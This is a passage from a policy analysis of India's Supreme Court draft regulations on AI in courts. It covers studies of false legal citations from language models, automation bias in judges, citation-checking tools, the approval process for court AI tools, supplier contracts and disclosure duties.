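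*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) covers more recent models. The researchers gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 resulting case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The table applies these rates to the invented order with 40 citations.

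| Source of the error rate | False citations | Chance of at least one fake, unchecked | Chance after a reviewer catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | nearly 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 39% | 5% |
| Invented example | 2% | 55% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 93% | 23% |

All eight models were at some point the default for free ChatGPT users, so a litigant without a lawyer, or a judge without an approved tool, would probably have used one like them. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, though the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is a reason not to assume so. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, so reviewers have more citations to check and each one is harder to check.

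These rates leave out real cases cited for points they do not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters by mid-October 2026, and 933 of them involved this kind of error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether an authority supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date, not merely whether it exists. An Indian judge could accurately quote a genuine ruling that a larger bench has since overruled.

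Demir tested one version of this problem in October 2026, using 5,314 excerpts from American judgments. For each excerpt, a model had to choose which of several legal holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case, so the correct response was "none of these". Six language models picked a wrong holding in these items at rates from 38%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 86%. Claude Haiku 5.5, another recent model, was wrong 81% of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may make this mistake less often. But a court processing millions of documents would be tempted to buy cheap models.

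Lawyers make mistakes too. *VLAIR*, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025, compared three specialised products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could not use generative AI on 200 American legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time. The lawyers were accurate 71% of the time, according to a press release from Alexi, one of the vendors. The AI products also scored higher on the quality of their sources, but questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction lowered the average score by 14 points.

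The comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Lawyers tended to give shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication. Still, AI should be compared with real lawyers, who also make mistakes. For a court, it would be more useful to know whether a judge makes fewer serious errors with an AI tool than without one.

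None of these tests used Indian law. Results would also depend on the database used for checking, because a genuine case missing from it can look like a fake. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with reported hallucination rates.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves. A reviewer may follow bad advice or miss something the machine left out. A related effect is anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their estimate towards it, even if the figure is irrelevant.

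Judges are susceptible to anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases affected their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a German experiment from 2006 in which legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave about five. If dice can influence a sentence, a recommendation from an official court tool probably can too. Regulation 40's instruction to use "independent professional judgment" would not prevent this, since people are usually unaware that they are being anchored.

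Evidence from working courts is less worrying, because judges seem quite willing to disregard a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on these scores and describe the effect of AI advice on bail and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". Officials in the Dane County trial responded to the score but did not simply follow it.

A chatbot gives reasons as well as a recommendation, which may make it harder to disregard. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, the American judge Schlegel warns that the tool tends to build an argument for whatever conclusion the prompt hints at. A judge leaning towards eviction could ask why the tenant should lose and get a polished answer that seems to confirm the judge's view. This would be confirmation bias as much as automation bias, and a reviewer who had written the prompt would be badly placed to notice it.

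The Indian fake-precedent cases show that human review can fail at more than one level. In September 2026, two months after the guarantee ruling, the Supreme Court set aside a customs penalty of Rs 425 crore because the officer who imposed it had relied on fake citations. The Gujarat High Court had already confirmed the penalty (Jhumkhawala, 2026, *Nothing about a fake citation looks fake*). The reviewing courts may have trusted the earlier decision-maker or been short of time, so these cases are not evidence of automation bias in particular.

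AI help can also improve judges' work. In the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, districts with more trained users resolved more cases. For each question, JudgeGPT searched about 129,000 rulings and statutes and retrieved ten passages. Its answers cited these in footnotes, which judges could open to read the source. Mehmood and colleagues gave one group of judges six 90-minute sessions on using the tool, with repeated practice in checking its output. This training seems to have shifted judges towards editing and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

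The researchers measured quality by having a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the trial began. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of pairs from judges with the tool and specific training, compared with 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers compared a sample of the pairs without knowing which opinion was written first. Their combined verdict matched the model's 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

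This is encouraging but leaves the main question about human review open. Judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of their course, so they may have chosen their best work. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) also points out that the researchers do not report hallucination rates, so it is unclear how many false answers the judges received or caught. Regulation 49 of the draft would require similar training, including on spotting hallucinations, for Indian judges and staff who have to use AI. Judges used JudgeGPT much more after specific training, which suggests that Indian courses should include practice on the actual tool.

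Human review can also make a procedure seem fairer than it is. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm. The experiments tested whether human review could close the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. Public approval of human review would not show whether the human had caught any errors, which a court would have to measure separately.

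### Ways to strengthen the check

Automatic citation checks are the most obvious addition. Liu and colleagues tested such checks by planting false citations and misstatements in excerpts from American legal briefs and adding some rulings that language models had described wrongly. GPT-5, working in several steps with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. It also found more than ten real citation mistakes that lawyers had made before language models existed.

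False alarms were a serious weakness, since only 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct. Claude Code, an AI agent running the newer model Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms (76% of its flags were correct) but found only 63% of the errors. About half the excerpts contained a planted error. Errors would be rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the flags would be false. Reviewers who learn that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them.

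Many false alarms came from gaps in the records. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free American database, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. India has the same problem. Grayscope Verify, sold by Jhumkhawala's company, compares citations with a free library of reported Supreme Court judgments going back to 1950. It was still adding High Court and tribunal judgments in September 2026, so a district judge who cited a genuine ruling of the local High Court might have got a warning.

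The courts hold the original judgments and could build a more complete check themselves. Regulation 19 permits AI for "citation verification", but the draft does not require it. A new rule could stop a court from issuing an order until software had matched every citation to the official record. Confirming only that a case exists does not require AI. According to Jhumkhawala, the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association said in its comments on the draft that citation verification must remain a human function. Such a rule would be compatible with that position if the software only flagged problems and a person still read the rulings.

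In the invented order, a program that caught 80% of the fakes before the human reviewer saw them would cut the remaining risk from 8% to about 1.6% if the program and the reviewer missed different errors. In practice, both would probably miss the subtle ones.

A second AI model can also check the first. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a much cheaper model agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, at about 1% extra cost, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir calculates that if a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best setting for most pairs of models sends more than half of all items to a person. Wrong citations have very serious consequences under India's rule, so a court that set its system to avoid them would save much less time than the vendor might promise.

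Citation checks cannot detect a fact that is missing from a summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes tools that point out omissions and unsupported claims to a human checker. The draft rules could require such tools for summaries of evidence, along with a link from each statement to its source page.

For advice on outcomes and sentences, the better remedy is to have judges decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A judge would record a provisional decision, read the recommendation, and then explain any change. An appeal court could use this record to check for what the draft calls "independent judicial evaluation". The records would also show how often the advice changed judges' decisions and in which direction.

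The rule takes up the judge's time, since the judge must form a provisional view before getting any help. The judge may also become attached to that view and ignore a good objection. Having the tool present the strongest case against it could reduce this risk. The rule makes less sense for legal research or translation, where the judge needs the output to form a view at all.

The draft requires yearly audits of AI systems, but it does not require courts to measure how well their reviewers perform. To test whether reviewers are really checking, the AI Secretariat could have a second person recheck a random sample of the outputs that officers accepted, and could plant known errors in reviewers' training files. If a group of reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the nine-in-ten assumption in the invented example would have some support, though people may be more careful when they know they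 are being tested.

Samples would be especially useful for administrative tools that no longer need individual checks. If a tool makes errors in 1% of its outputs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The AI Secretariat could require an error-free sample of that size before it certifies a tool, and another after every major software update. For a tool that rejects petitions, the sample should include only rejections, because a mistaken rejection can make someone lose their case.

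## Permitted uses and the approval of an AI tool

Under the draft, a court would need written approval before using any AI tool. In most courts, a committee of High Court judges would decide, and it would have to start from a presumption in favour of AI. How strict the committees would be is hard to predict, because nobody has yet written the form for assessing a tool, and testing a tool first is optional.

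### The presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 of the Supreme Court of India's draft encourages AI that "demonstrably" helps the courts, but also presumes in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise". "Demonstrably" suggests that a tool's supporters must first show that it works, while "unless proved otherwise" suggests that its opponents must show that it does not. A committee with no evidence either way could cite the first phrase to wait or the second to go ahead.

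A committee that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons, and any restriction may go only as far as the concern requires. If a translation tool worked well in Hindi but badly in Santali, the committee should approve it for Hindi instead of rejecting it altogether. Under Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", courts should prefer active and responsible adoption, all else being equal. The regulation also requires due regard for the draft's other principles, so it should matter mainly in close cases.

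*Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission by Mishra, Narain and colleagues from a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University, objects that the draft requires reasons for restricting AI but not for adopting it. It argues that this reverses the proper burden, since whoever brings a poorly understood system into a court should have to justify it, and the people it affects should not have to prove harm. The claim about reasons is correct for the uses listed in regulation 19, but for an unlisted use the authority must record reasons whether it agrees or refuses. Regulation 11 also requires reasons for letting a court use an approved tool for a new purpose.

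Mondaq's *Critical analysis of India's draft regulations for use of artificial intelligence* also identifies a reversal of the usual precautionary approach, but accepts that the aim is to prevent bureaucratic inertia. That aim is reasonable, because officials are more likely to suffer for approving a bad tool than for blocking a useful one. A duty to explain refusals corrects this imbalance. Requiring officials to explain approvals too would take little extra work and would let litigants examine the reasons later.

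Mishra and colleagues also worry that a Chief Justice could relax the ban on predicting the outcome of disputes, because it is in regulation 16 and not among the prohibitions in regulation 20, which a Chief Justice cannot relax. But a Chief Justice also cannot make changes that violate the general principles in Chapter II, which includes regulation 16. The ban is therefore better protected than they suggest, though moving it to regulation 20 would remove the doubt.

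### The eleven permitted uses

Regulation 19 gives eleven examples of permitted uses. All of them need prior written approval, and officers nominated for the purpose must supervise and verify the work. Four of the uses also require a further check specific to that use.

| Kind of work | Permitted uses | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Running the registry | (a) Case management, hearing lists and docket prioritisation; (e) filing help, record management and "judicial resource allocation"; (j) analysis of backlogs and court performance; (k) notices, summonses and standard forms | None |
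| Checking documents | (h) Verifying authenticity and detecting fraud in administrative processes | A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it |
| Recording and language | (b) Transcription; (c) translation; (g) accessibility services; (i) anonymising judgments and records for publication | For (b), a Designated Officer certifies accuracy; for (c), a person compares the translation with the original |
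| Research | (d) Legal research, citation checks and document summaries | None |
| Helping the public | (f) Chatbots that explain court services and procedure | People oversee how the chatbot works |

Anonymisation should also have its own check. If a tool leaves a rape complainant's name in a published judgment, copies may spread before anyone notices, and the court cannot recall them.

Docket prioritisation is the most sensitive of the registry tasks, because in a court with a long queue the order of hearings can decide how long someone stays in jail. In the Supreme Court this power belongs to the Chief Justice, as "master of the roster". Dwivedi, the Supreme Court lawyer who opposes any role for AI in outcomes, told Supreme Court Observer that well-designed software could make the allocation of cases more transparent and check a power now concentrated in one office. Dwivedi also conceded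 that such a tool would rely only on lawyers' pleadings, which are often one-sided. Lawyers would soon learn which words moved a case up the list. Dwivedi proposes making parties pay costs for inaccurate pleadings, but a court would discover the inaccuracy only after the case had moved up the list.

"Court performance assessment" is vague enough to include software that ranks individual judges. Mishra and colleagues would limit it to institutional measures such as backlogs. Ranking judges by the number of cases they close would reward them for taking easy cases first. The draft's ban on continuous monitoring of judicial officers might prevent this, but the ban exempts monitoring that a law authorises.

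National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes limiting chatbots to procedural information, help with navigating the court and administrative queries. It would also require them to work in all 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. The Supreme Court's own translation programme covers only 16 of these, so applying the requirement strictly could keep a useful Hindi or Tamil chatbot offline until a good Bodo version was available.

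### Tools already in Indian courts

Translation is the largest known use. The Supreme Court launched SUVAS, its translation software, in November 2019. ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages* described an early plan to reduce human intervention in translation. According to the Press Information Bureau's government bulletin *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), the programme now covers 18 languages, and committees of the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee quality.

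LawChakra's *Union Law Minister Arjun Ram Meghwal* reports the minister's count of more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments in Hindi and 42,000 in regional languages. The combined 78,000 is better read as a count of translations, since one judgment can appear in several languages. If the other 17 languages share the 42,000, the average is about 2,500 each, so Hindi readers can find far more judgments than readers of most other languages.

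These totals do not show how good the translations are. Mishra and colleagues point out that the courts have published no assessment of whether SUVAS and their other AI tools met their objectives, how often the tools make errors, or what incidents have occurred. A legal translation can read smoothly and still turn "may" into "shall". Bilingual lawyers could estimate how often such errors occur by checking a few hundred randomly chosen passages in each language.

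The Supreme Court's system transcribes oral arguments in near real time, and people check the text before it is final. It was first used in Constitution Benches, the larger benches that decide major constitutional questions. By March 2025 the Court had extended it to regular hearings on Thursdays, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). A nervous witness speaking a local dialect in a noisy district courtroom is much harder to transcribe than a practised lawyer arguing in English before the Supreme Court. Success in New Delhi is therefore weak evidence of how well the system that Kerala has made compulsory for witness statements will work.

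The Supreme Court registry and the engineering institute IIT Madras built a tool that reads scanned copies of new petitions and flags defects, such as formatting errors or breaches of the filing rules. The registry had given the prototype to 200 Advocates-on-Record by March 2025, and the tool was still in its pilot phase in February 2026. According to an answer published by the Parliament of India, the Court was also testing prototypes to cure defects and extract data from filings. The registry's officers still decide whether to accept a petition.

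Judges have several other tools. LegRAA analyses documents and extracts legal references, and ASR-SHRUTI turns dictation into text. SUPACE, which the Court launched in April 2021 to find precedents and organise the facts of a case, was still experimental almost five years later. The long pilot may mean that the Court is being cautious or that judges do not find the tool useful, and outsiders cannot tell which without a published evaluation.

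The courts have published little about costs either. The Press Information Bureau gives a budget of Rs 7,210 crore (about 72 billion rupees) for the third phase of the e-Courts project, which started in 2023 and also pays for much ordinary digitisation. Some of this is for "Future Technological Advancement", including AI and blockchain, but the Bureau's bulletin gives no separate figure. Nobody can therefore calculate what a translated judgment or an hour of transcribed argument costs, or compare it with the cost of human work.

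Justice A. Muhamed Mustaque, Chief Justice of the Sikkim High Court, argued that courts should identify their core systemic problems before adopting technology, according to a press release from the Supreme Court of India (2026).

### Who would approve new tools

The Apex Body would set minimum standards for all courts. It would have at least twelve members: two Supreme Court judges, two High Court Chief Justices, two other High Court judges, a member from a leading institution, a senior official from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, experts in finance and cyber security, at least one advocate, and the professor who heads the AI field at the National Judicial Academy. The Chief Justice of India would choose ten of the twelve, and would set the tenure and removal terms for members who do not sit ex officio.

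The draft calls this body "permanent, full-time", but half its members would be sitting judges with cases to hear. Much of the work would probably pass to its five committees, which cover judicial tools, technology, finance, case data and cyber security, and to a research centre called CoRE-AI.

The Supreme Court and every High Court would have an AI Committee of at least three judges and a senior member of the AI Secretariat. The Supreme Court's present committee already has three judges: Narasimha, K.V. Viswanathan and Joymalya Bagchi. The committees would meet at least once every three months. They could invite more members from the Secretariat, but would have no seat for an advocate or an outside technical expert.

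An officer of District Judge rank would head each Secretariat, with a staff of specialists in court administration, technology, data science and law. The Chief Justice of "the respective High Court" would designate this officer. The Supreme Court must have a Secretariat too, but the drafters seem to have forgotten to provide for appointing its head.

The Apex Body and the AI Committees have overlapping approval powers. Regulation 24 lets the Apex Body approve AI systems for "Court processes" generally, and regulation 33 gives each AI Committee the same power within its own jurisdiction.

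| Where a court would use the tool | Bodies with power to approve it |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Apex Body and the Supreme Court's AI Committee |
| High Court or district court | That High Court's AI Committee and, read literally, the Apex Body |
| National tribunal | The Supreme Court's AI Committee and, read literally, the Apex Body |
| State tribunal | The High Court's AI Committee and, read literally, the Apex Body |
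| Any court, for some administrative tools | The AI Secretariat |

The draft has no rule for disagreements between these bodies. If a High Court's committee rejected a tool, the supplier might try the Apex Body next. The definition of Appropriate Authority suggests that the drafters meant the Apex Body to approve tools only for the Supreme Court, and adding a few words to regulation 24 could confirm this. The Supreme Court's own AI Committee would still have a competing power.

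A more serious objection, from Mishra and colleagues, is that the Apex Body could approve AI tools that two of its own committees would build and deploy. They argue that a body cannot independently supervise systems it builds, and they want separate institutions to build and regulate them. The risk is greatest when an in-house tool has already taken years of work and public money, because rejecting it would mean admitting failure.

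### A transcription tool from proposal to use

Suppose a company offers the Bombay High Court a tool that transcribes witness testimony in Marathi and English. The company itself would first need written approval from the High Court's AI Committee, after an evaluation of the company's technical capability, legal compliance, ethical standards, data security practices and finances. Regulation 46 applies to anyone who provides "any service in connection with" a court AI system, so the firm that rents out the servers would also need approval. Government bodies are exempt from this step because the definition of a private entity excludes them.

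The tool would then need a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment. Under regulation 35 this must cover:

- the tool's purpose, architecture and functioning;
- the nature, source, quality and representativeness of its training data;
- the risks of bias, error, hallucination and misuse;
- weaknesses in cyber security, and the protection of data;
- explainability and human review;
- procedures for reporting incidents and redressing harm.

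The draft requires somebody to submit an assessment but does not specify who writes it. In practice, this would probably be the company, which wants the sale. Jodhpur's submission would require CoRE-AI or an outside panel to independently review assessments for high-risk tools. CoRE-AI would be independent of the company and the High Court, but it would report to the Apex Body, so only an outside panel could independently review assessments for the Apex Body's own tools.

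The list also does not require the company to show that its tool has benefits, such as being faster, cheaper or more accurate than the court's stenographers. This is strange, because the rules are meant to encourage AI that demonstrably reduces delay. The Apex Body's finance committee would oversee cost-benefit evaluations, but approval would not depend on one.

The usual measure of a transcription tool is its word error rate:

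WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the witness said. If a witness says 6,000 words in an hour and the tool has a 5% error rate, the transcript contains about 300 errors. Most may be harmless, such as a misspelt street name. But if one in a hundred of the errors changes the meaning, the transcript still has about three serious errors, so the committee should ask for a separate count of those.

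An average can also hide poor results for some witnesses. A tool with an overall error rate of 5% might get 4% of words wrong for nine witnesses out of ten and 14% wrong for the tenth, who speaks a dialect that was rare in the training data. The draft requires an assessment of whether training data is representative, but measuring error rates for each group of speakers would be more informative, and the court could do it without seeing that data.

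The committee could next order Controlled Environment Testing, which keeps the tool's output out of real cases. The test would have a time limit and written criteria, including accuracy, reliability and fairness. But under regulation 36 the authority "may" order a test "in suitable cases", so the committee could approve the tool on the company's paperwork alone. Jodhpur's submission would make testing compulsory for high-risk applications. That would be an improvement, but the draft would first need to define "high-risk".

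Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction in testing a tool under real conditions while keeping it away from real cases. The court could avoid this for transcription by running the tool on a separate recorder while the stenographer makes the official record. Officials could then compare the two texts without showing the judge the AI version. The problem is harder for a tool that advises judges, because the main question is how judges would respond to the advice.

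Even this test would need several permissions. The recordings contain personal data, which nobody may use to test an AI system without the authority's prior approval. Sending them to the company's servers would need another written authorisation. Regulation 48 also requires the court to anonymise personal data before testing if this is feasible and the data would still be useful. Removing a witness's voice would make the recording useless for testing transcription, so the court would probably have to test with recordings that aren't anonymised and keep them on its own machines.

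The AI Committee then decides in writing. The draft sets no deadline, and a committee that meets quarterly could easily take six months. If the committee approves the tool, the court adds it to its AI Register, with its purpose, its supplier, the approval date, any conditions and the records of its assessments, audits and incidents. Supreme Court Observer says the register records version updates, but regulation 37 does not list them. The regulation anticipates that the court will publish the register on its website, subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security. Those exceptions should not prevent a court from publishing at least the name, purpose and measured error rate of every tool.

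Every transcript would then need a Designated Officer's certificate. Before approval, the committee should settle how many officers this will take, because the time they spend checking could cancel out the time the tool saves.

Suppliers often update their models, and a new version may perform differently from the one the committee approved. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights organisation, criticises the draft for lacking a specific rule on reviewing updates. Jodhpur's submission proposes that any material update suspend the approval until a fast reassessment. If the supplier updated its model every week, that rule could leave the court without a usable tool for much of the year. It would be more practical to keep using the approved version, test each new one on the same set of recordings, and switch only if the new version makes no more errors than the approved one for any group of speakers.

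### The fast route for administrative tools

The AI Secretariat could approve some tools without waiting for the judges. A tool would qualify if it does purely administrative work without using parties' personal data, has no effect on adjudicatory functions, and is functionally similar to one that the Appropriate Authority has already approved. Regulations 34(4) and 46(7) both contain these conditions, but only regulation 46(7) sets a thirty-day limit. Because that regulation is in the chapter on private suppliers, a tool that a court built itself may have no deadline.

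The draft does not specify what happens if the 30 days pass without a decision. Silence should not count as consent, because regulation 19 requires approval in writing, but a supplier could argue otherwise by citing the presumption in favour of AI.

The condition on personal data would exclude tools that handle daily hearing lists, summonses or petitions from the fast route, because these documents all contain parties' names. The route would suit a program that allocates courtrooms or one that counts pending cases from figures without names. If the drafters want to speed up routine registry work, they will need a different test.

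The similarity condition, by contrast, may be too loose. Two chatbots that both explain filing fees are functionally similar even if one is right 99% of the time and the other 80%. Mishra and colleagues object that the condition treats AI tools as static when they may change. One useful limit is that the earlier tool must have had the Appropriate Authority's approval, so the Secretariat could not approve a second tool because it resembles the first, and then a third because it resembles the second.

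It is also unclear whether these tools would need an impact assessment, because Regulation 35 places that duty on the Appropriate Authority, and the Secretariat is a separate body. The Secretariat could also certify an administrative tool as reliable, which ends individual checks of its output. A single office could therefore approve a tool without a full assessment and then exempt it from human review.

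Jodhpur's submission proposes basing the fast route on risk instead of administrative purpose, with a short preliminary assessment for every tool. DSCI's summary describes the route as one for "low-risk" administrative tools, although the draft does not use that term. A risk test would probably work better. A program that merges names into a standard notice uses personal data but is easy to check. One that moves urgent cases up or down the list could do serious harm even if it used no names.

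### The first year

An authority could take six months to publish its standard assessment form. Until then, it could delay approvals or accept assessments in whatever format suppliers chose. Accepting any format would fill the register with documents that are hard to compare.

Each Appropriate Authority would write its own form, so there could be 26, one for the Apex Body and one for each High Court. A small company selling a Marathi transcription tool in several states might have to repeat much of its paperwork. The Apex Body could prevent this by issuing a common form as one of its minimum standards, ideally before any court brings the rules into force.

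The one-year grace period for tools already in use is sensible for SUVAS, since suddenly withdrawing the tool would deprive many people of judgments they can read. But an AI Secretariat's review would check only whether a tool complies with the rules, not whether it works well. Mishra and colleagues want continued use to depend on an independent, published evaluation. The Secretariats could start with tools that create evidence, such as those that transcribe testimony, because their errors can affect a verdict before anyone discovers them.

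### Supplier contracts and court data

Regulation 46 lists twelve subjects that every contract with a private supplier must cover, including incident reporting, the Secretariat's right to inspect the system, liability for harm, and an indemnity that protects the court if the supplier's product is defective. Small companies may struggle to offer that indemnity, since one bad transcript could lead to a retrial.

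DSCI's summary lists court ownership of all court data and AI outputs among the mandatory protections, but the draft rules only require the contract to include provisions on ownership and access. They do not say who must be the owner. If a supplier develops a tool with court data or resources, however, the court must keep ownership of the tool or a perpetual royalty-free licence to use it. If the court had only a licence, the supplier could still sell the tool to law firms. The supplier could not claim exclusive rights to a tool it had developed mainly with judicial data or public resources.

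Systems that process sensitive judicial data must run on the court's own premises or on a "sovereign cloud". The draft does not define this term, which usually means servers under national control. Sensitive judicial data includes any information that identifies a party, witness or lawyer, so the rule would apply to nearly every tool that reads a case file and would prohibit pasting a petition into an ordinary public chatbot.

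The definition of an "external system" covers any server that the court or the Appropriate Authority does not own, manage or directly control. This seems to include the servers of the National Informatics Centre, the government agency that helps to run the translation programme. If so, a court would need written authorisation to send sensitive data even to this long-standing partner. Jodhpur's submission would exempt the agency and approved sovereign clouds, provided they followed the courts' data rules.

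Contracts must also require complete technical documentation of a system's architecture and training data. The companies behind the best-known commercial models do not publish this information and might refuse to give it to a court even in confidence. Together with the hosting rule, this requirement would push courts towards models they can download and run themselves, ideally ones whose developers have documented the training data. Such models would keep case files under the courts' control but might be less accurate than the best commercial ones. In the April press release, Justice Bindal of the Supreme Court raised concerns about open-source platforms and the confidentiality of data. That risk depends mainly on where the software runs, since an open model on a court's own server need not send anything outside.

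Under the draft, a supplier's contract must prohibit retraining or modifying a model with court data unless the AI Committee approves in writing. Regulation 20 separately requires the Appropriate Authority's approval to train on personal data. The AI Committee is the Appropriate Authority in a High Court, but the Apex Body has that role in the Supreme Court, so a supplier there might need permission from both.

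Anonymisation is the main protection for people whose cases end up in training data. The draft rules define it strictly, as an irreversible process that leaves nobody identifiable, directly or indirectly, but they require it only as far as is technically feasible without making the data unfit for its purpose. Court records are especially hard to anonymise because the facts of a case can identify people. For example, a judgment about a schoolteacher's murder in a small village on a known date identifies the family even if it names no one. Mishra and colleagues recommend safeguards against re-identification, with legal consequences for anyone who does it.

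They would go further and forbid the use of court data, anonymised or not, to train any external or supplier-run model until the judiciary has a comprehensive data policy. They argue that holding litigants' data to decide their cases does not entitle a court to build software with it. This is a strong point, because litigants have no real choice about giving a court personal information. But a long ban would also hurt litigants, because a transcription model that isn't trained on testimony from Indian courtrooms will probably keep making mistakes with local accents and legal terms. Courts could make an exception for recordings whose speakers had agreed to their use, provided that refusing had no effect on the case.

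### The Advocates-on-Record and other responses

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association sent the committee a clause-by-clause report in July 2026. According to LiveLaw, the association's main recommendation is that courts should not use AI in functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards exist. The association counts some administrative work among these functions, such as listing urgent cases and finding defects in filings.

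The report also argues that modern generative AI cannot genuinely explain its output, and objects to the draft's conflicting rules on opaque systems. It recommends banning these systems from high-risk uses. For other uses, it recommends both a human in the loop and a human "on the loop", which usually means someone who monitors the whole system and can step in. The second role would fill a gap in the draft, because an officer who checks one transcript at a time may not notice that the tool fails with a particular dialect.

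The Association wants court records to stay on sovereign infrastructure because it is concerned about foreign technology companies. It also calls for immediate audits of SUPACE, SUVAS, real-time transcription, AI-assisted e-filing and SuSahayak, the Supreme Court's website assistant. Immediate audits are feasible because the tools are few and known, and the Supreme Court could order them without waiting for regulations.

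The Association criticises the number of overlapping bodies and the small role of advocates in them. Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* that the Association welcomed the attempt to regulate but asked for a phased rollout. Advocates have a professional interest in gaining seats on these bodies, but they also use the filing system daily and would be among the first to notice a faulty defect checker. That is a good reason to give them a place on each High Court's AI Committee.

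The National Law University, Jodhpur, is more favourable to adoption. It would accept documentation and proof of reliability, instead of a full explanation, for lower-risk tools such as translation and the screening of electronic filings. It would expressly permit software that forecasts delays and schedules, and would allow online dispute resolution in very small civil matters but not in criminal cases. Its proposals would speed up approval of the tools that are easiest to check and require testing and outside review for high-risk ones.

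The draft would need little change to allow the Association's phased rollout, because each Chief Justice could bring different provisions into force on different dates. A High Court could first set up its AI Committee, register and assessment form. It could then approve tools that translate published judgments and prepare standard notices, and measure their errors for a year before considering AI for testimony or the order of hearings.

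## Disclosure by lawyers, litigants and courts

The draft would let lawyers and litigants use AI without permission, but they would have to declare it whenever they filed something that AI had helped to prepare. Courts would have to disclose their own use. The published text does not include the forms for either declaration. A separate rule, placed inside a definition, would prohibit filing AI-generated content without central verification.

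### Who must tell whom

Regulation 43 of the Supreme Court of India's draft creates five duties.

| Who discloses | When | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party or lawyer | On filing a document, pleading or evidence that an AI tool helped to prepare or submit | That AI assisted, on the form in Annexure I | The court |
| Party or lawyer | When the court asks | Which tool, the nature and extent of its help, and the steps taken to check the output | The court |
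| Anyone who uses synthetic data | In any judicial proceeding | The use, in a form the Appropriate Authority prescribes | The court |
| Court | When a tool materially assists case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect the proceedings | That AI assisted | The parties |
| Court | On any use of AI in a court process | The use, on the form in Annexure II | Not stated |

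A court must inform the parties only when a tool "materially assists", but a lawyer must declare any use in preparing a document. The lawyer's declaration goes to the court, and the draft does not mention the opposing side, which has the strongest reason to check the filing. The opponent would probably receive the declaration with the other papers, but the regulation should require this.

The courts' duty to inform the parties has a serious gap. The duty covers case management, document analysis, judicial administration and the permitted uses listed in regulation 19, but neither list includes advice on who should win a case or how long a sentence should be. The Annexure II declaration should cover such advice, because it applies to any AI use that a court initiates. However, the declaration does not specify who must be told, so a judge could argue that a form in an internal file is enough.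 Regulation 20 also bans "undisclosed" AI from processes that may materially affect a party's rights, but it does not specify who must be told either.

Mishra and colleagues propose a fuller notice to litigants, disclosing that the judge had consulted AI, what kind of output it gave, and whether the judge followed it. They would not make judges give reasons merely for departing from the AI's recommendation, since a judgment should stand on its own reasoning. The notice would give losing parties another argument on appeal, and a judge might object that it exposes confidential deliberations. But a party cannot challenge advice it does not know about, and the stakes are higher here than for a hearing list.

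The draft requires "timely" notice, which should mean notice before the order is issued. If the company law tribunal in the guarantee dispute had circulated its six authorities before signing the order, Essel's lawyers could have looked them up in an afternoon. If they had been notified afterwards, they could only have appealed.

Routine tools need simpler disclosure. If a court sent every party a separate notice each day that software had prepared its hearing list, people would soon learn to ignore notices. One standing notice on the court's website and at the top of each list would be enough. Courts could reserve individual notices for AI that transcribes a party's testimony, summarises its evidence or advises the judge.

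### The missing forms

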